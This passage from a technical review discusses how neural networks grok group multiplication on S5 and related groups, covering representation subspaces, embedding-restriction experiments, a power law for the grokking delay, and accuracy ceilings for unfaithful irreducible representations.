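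2. Completeness. The subspace must contain all d² directions of each irrep in the set. The score tr( ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) ) multiplies entries of ρ(a) by entries of ρ(b), so if the embedding lacks an entry, every term containing it disappears and the margin shrinks.

These conditions alone do not determine a unique subspace, since the full 120-dimensional space and the subspace of any faithful irrep meet both. Jeong and colleagues therefore focus on the minimal right subspace, which uses the faithful set of irreps with the smallest total dimension. In S5, the standard and standard-sign irreps tie for smallest, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions.

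Jeong and colleagues' uniqueness theorem rules out subspaces that are not built from whole irreps. It uses a symmetry of the task. Multiplying a on the left by g and b on the right by h turns the answer ab into g(ab)h, which relabels the elements but preserves the structure of the table. Jeong and colleagues require a suitable subspace to stay the same under either kind of multiplication, and they prove that a subspace does so if and only if it is the complete subspace of some set of irreps, with complex irreps included in conjugate pairs.

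The standard irrep shows why the theorem needs both left and right multiplication. Its matrix entries form a 4 by 4 grid. Since ρ(gx) = ρ(g)ρ(x), left multiplication mixes the entries within each column, and right multiplication mixes the entries within each row. A single column is therefore stable under left multiplication but not right, and only the whole grid is stable under both. For the seven irreps of S5, this leaves 2⁷ = 128 possible subspaces, 124 of them faithful. Reducing these 124 to two requires the preference for small subspaces, which does not follow from the symmetry.

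A network can also give the right answers without a complete irrep. In the ρ-set circuit that Wu and colleagues found in many of their S5 networks, the neurons for the standard irrep use only four of its 16 directions for a and four for b. Replacing a with ak and b with k⁻¹b is a further symmetry of the table, because it leaves the product unchanged. Character scores also stay the same under this replacement. In the ρ-set circuit, the replacement changes the scores of wrong answers, but the right answer still comes first. A network can therefore solve the task without respecting all of its symmetries, and the theorem does not restrict such a network.

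### Starting in the right subspace

In their main experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained the usual one-hidden-layer network on S5 and, at every step, removed any part of the embeddings that lay outside a minimal right subspace. The median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150. The restricted networks did not need weight decay to generalize. They also compared this restriction with several others:

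| Treatment of the embeddings | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep them in the right subspace throughout | Groks at step 150 (median) |
| Project them onto it once, before training | Groks at steps 240 to 270 |
| Penalize the part outside it | Groks |
| Keep them in a random subspace of the same size | Never fits the training data |
| Allow any k directions, for k up to 48 | No faster than usual |
| Keep half of an irrep's directions | Never groks |
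| Keep the 16 strongest directions of a trained network | Groks, then stalls at 97% accuracy |

The speed-up therefore depends on which directions the embeddings use, not just on how few there are.

The failure with half an irrep supports the completeness condition, but it is also compatible with the ρ-set circuit. In suitable axes, that circuit needs one column of ρ(a) and one row of ρ(b). Two columns of the grid would include the column needed for a but not the whole row needed for b. A network confined to one fixed half cannot choose different directions for its two inputs, as an unrestricted network can.

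### How the delay depends on the starting point

Starting closer to the right subspace also shortens the delay. Jeong and colleagues measure closeness by alignment, the share of an embedding's squared length that lies in the subspace. A random embedding has an alignment of about 16/120, or 0.133. They rotated the initial embeddings to various alignments α₀ without changing their length, and found that the grokking step τ follows

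τ = t₀ + C · α₀^(−p),

where t₀, C and p are constants fitted to the runs. The idea behind the formula is that a head start compounds. Suppose, for example, that alignment α grows at a rate of kα^(p+1) and the network groks soon after α reaches a threshold α*. The time to reach the threshold is then

(α₀^(−p) − α*^(−p)) / (kp),

which has the same form. The fitted exponent was 3.2, so doubling the initial alignment cuts the part of the delay that depends on it about ninefold.

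They registered this formula and four alternatives before seeing the data. When they fitted it to the rotated runs alone, it predicted a median grokking step of 63,158 for the untouched runs, 1.4% below the actual figure. The alternatives missed by at least 29%. As a control, they rotated embeddings by the same amounts towards a random 16-dimensional subspace, and the delay did not change.

This is good evidence for the general form of the law, but the 1.4% error overstates its precision. The number of steps to grok varies almost sixfold across the untouched runs, so the median of 20 runs is uncertain by much more than 1.4%. A second set of seeds also gave an exponent of 4.4.

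Initial alignment also doesn't explain why some untouched runs take much longer than others. In an embedding with 256 random coordinates, alignment typically varies by only about 2% from seed to seed, which would change the delay by about 7% with an exponent of 3.2. Some other feature of the initial weights must account for most of the variation in delay.

### Whether alignment causes the delay to end

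In runs without intervention, the embeddings move towards the right subspace long before test accuracy rises. On its own, this timing is weak evidence that the movement causes generalization because, as Sivasankar points out, anything that changes while a network fits its training data will precede grokking. In all 179 runs that grokked in that study, memorization also preceded grokking, and the step at which neurons synchronized barely predicted when the network grokked.

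Jeong and colleagues therefore paused untouched runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings towards the right subspace and resumed training. This shortened the delay on all five seeds, by a median factor of 2.2. Pausing and resuming without a rotation had no effect. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.4, as one would expect if the networks had already moved part of the way towards that subspace.

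Rotating the embeddings away from the subspace did not lengthen the delay. Training restored the lost alignment within 1,400 steps, whereas the power law would suggest a much longer delay. Alignment thus affects the delay but does not fully measure how much more training a network needs.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, reached a similar conclusion for modular addition. Howe added a training term that made a transformer represent certain input pairs alike. The network grokked sooner when these pairs had the same sum a + b. It still grokked when they had the same difference a − b, but not when they were grouped at random.

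But Howe also made networks grok a median of 8.6 times faster by limiting the size of their weights, which gives them no information about the task. In Jeong and colleagues' S5 runs, the delay ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps as they varied weight decay and gradient noise. Most of that variation came from weight decay, since increasing the power of the noise a hundredfold changed the delay by only about 10%. The speed at which training can change the embeddings matters as well as their direction.

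When Jeong and colleagues used small batches of data with AdamW, or gradient descent with momentum, networks with unrestricted embeddings generalized almost as soon as they memorized. Restricting the embeddings to the right subspace still made networks generalize 74 times sooner with AdamW and 22 times sooner with momentum.

### Why sign is never sufficient

Jeong and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, confining the embeddings to unfaithful irreps. The multiplication table limits the accuracy such a network can reach.

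Suppose that only sign is available. The network's output can then depend only on whether a and b are even or odd. Each of the four parity combinations covers 60 × 60 = 3,600 input pairs. For any a and any answer c of the correct parity, exactly one b gives ab = c, so each combination has 60 possible answers that occur 60 times each. The network must give the same output for every pair in a combination, so its best possible accuracy is 60/3,600, or 1/60.

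The same argument works for any group. If the kernel has |K| elements, the network can only distinguish inputs by their coset of the kernel. Each pair of cosets contains |K|² input pairs with |K| equally common answers, so accuracy on multiplication cannot exceed 1/|K|. With only the trivial irrep, the kernel is all of S5 and the limit is 1/120. More layers or longer training cannot help, because the network never receives the missing information.

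The trained networks matched these predictions closely. Of the 8,640 test pairs, networks with sign and the trivial irrep got 149 right, compared with a predicted 144 (1/60), and those with only the trivial irrep got 75 right, compared with a predicted 72 (1/120). The exact counts depend on which pairs are in the test set, and they were the same for all ten seeds. Jeong and colleagues extended the test to 163 combinations of group, task and unfaithful set, some involving tasks other than multiplication. Accuracy levelled off within 3.0% of the predicted ceiling on average and was never off by more than a fifth.

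A parity circuit alone cannot exceed 1.7% accuracy, so every successful S5 network needs at least one of the five larger irreps, even though sign appears early and often. This ceiling also helps explain what happens during the plateau. At step 10,000 of the untouched runs, sign made up 96% of the part of the logits that irreps account for. A faithful irrep later outgrew the sign component, which stayed about the same size.

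This result gives no reason to prefer a small faithful irrep over a large one. The two 5-dimensional irreps and the 6-dimensional one each have a ceiling of 100%, as do standard and standard-sign. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling experiments confirm a calculation about lost information, and that only the timing experiments support their claim that the delay is a search.

### What ordinary training selects

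All 20 untouched S5 runs settled on the same one of the two tied irreps, regardless of which had the larger share at the start. Jeong and colleagues identify it as the irrep of the coset circuit that Stander and colleagues described. That is the standard irrep, which all four of the 2023 MLPs also learned.

Small differences in the initial weights can change which of the two irreps wins. When Jeong and colleagues raised the initial alignment with standard-sign from 0.133 to 0.15, standard-sign won in three of ten runs, and at 0.18 it won in all ten. Random initialization in this architecture would almost never change the outcome this way, because the alignment of a 256-coordinate embedding has a standard deviation of only about 0.003.

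At the end of training, the untouched networks had a median alignment of 0.905 with the right subspace. A network that uses the standard representation and a little of the sign representation would have about the same alignment. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the standard representation accounted for 93.0% of the embeddings and sign for nearly all the rest.

The eight exceptions generalized fully, even though their final alignments were only between 0.33 and 0.58. If they used only standard and sign, sign would have to account for 42% to 67% of their embeddings, at least six times its share in the 2023 network. They more likely also used other faithful irreps, as the 2023 MLPs with three or four irreps did. Jeong and colleagues do not break down the remaining share by irrep, so their results do not show whether 5-dimensional irreps are present. But many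 of Stander and colleagues' networks mixed neurons for different subgroups, and F20 neurons, for example, belong to a 5-dimensional irrep.

When Jeong and colleagues confined embeddings to subspaces that only partly matched the right one, the networks needed an alignment of about 0.85 to 0.93 to grok, whereas unrestricted networks grokked at a median alignment of 0.545. An unrestricted network can use the rest of its embedding for other irreps, so it does not need to come as close to the minimal solution.

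Extra irreps may be a sign of a less efficient training run. The two least aligned networks were also the slowest to grok, and the 2023 S5 network with four irreps had a higher loss than those with two. But these networks still solve the task, and a theory that identifies only the minimal subspace does not predict which irreps they contain.

### Other splits, architectures and groups

Jeong and colleagues report that the networks ended in the same subspace on all five random training splits of the S5 table. The split did affect the delay before grokking in unrestricted networks, whose median grokking step ranged from about 73,000 to 85,000, while the median for restricted networks stayed at 150.

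The restriction also removed the delay in transformers with one to twelve layers and on twelve groups with up to 720 elements. These tests show that the right subspace is sufficient for fast generalization in many settings, but not that unrestricted networks end up using it. In the 2023 runs, two of the four S5 transformers learned the standard-sign representation instead of the standard one, so the tendency to learn the standard representation does not hold for every architecture.

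Chughtai and colleagues' other runs allow a broader check. The table's last column counts the networks that learned exactly one of the tied irreps and no other irrep except possibly sign.

| Group | Tied irreps | Size of each minimal right subspace | Networks with one tied irrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 2 | 16 of 120 dimensions | 6 of 8 |
| S6 | 4 | 25 of 720 | 4 of 8 |
| A5 | 2 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 8 |
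| C113 | 56 | 2 of 113 | 0 of 8 |

The best match is an S6 transformer that learned only 5d-b and so used exactly one minimal right subspace. The clearest counterexample is an A5 transformer that learned only the 4-dimensional standard irrep, although A5 has two faithful irreps of dimension 3. The standard irrep explained 99.9% of the network's embedding, so almost none of the embedding lay in either minimal right subspace. The network still had the lowest test loss of the eight A5 networks.

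The prediction is much less specific on C113 because all 56 frequencies are tied. It also gives too few irreps. One frequency is enough to identify every answer, but every C113 network used at least three.

Margin theory does not explain a preference for the minimal subspace on S5 either. Jeong and colleagues cite Morwani and colleagues to justify completeness, but in that theory the largest-margin network on S5 uses all six non-trivial irreps. A preference for fewer has to come from something else, such as weight decay or the limited number of neurons.

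Jeong and colleagues limit their claims to tasks in which the network receives the group elements directly. If an ordinary encoder processes the elements first, the subspace they compute works no better than a random one of the same size, and for tasks without algebraic structure the subspace is undefined. They also have no established mechanism for the power law and do not know why training always favors the same one of the tied irreps. Their symmetry argument applies equally to the standard and standard-sign irreps, so the explanation must lie in the network or its training. One possible explanation is that a circuit for the standard irrep needs fewer neurons.
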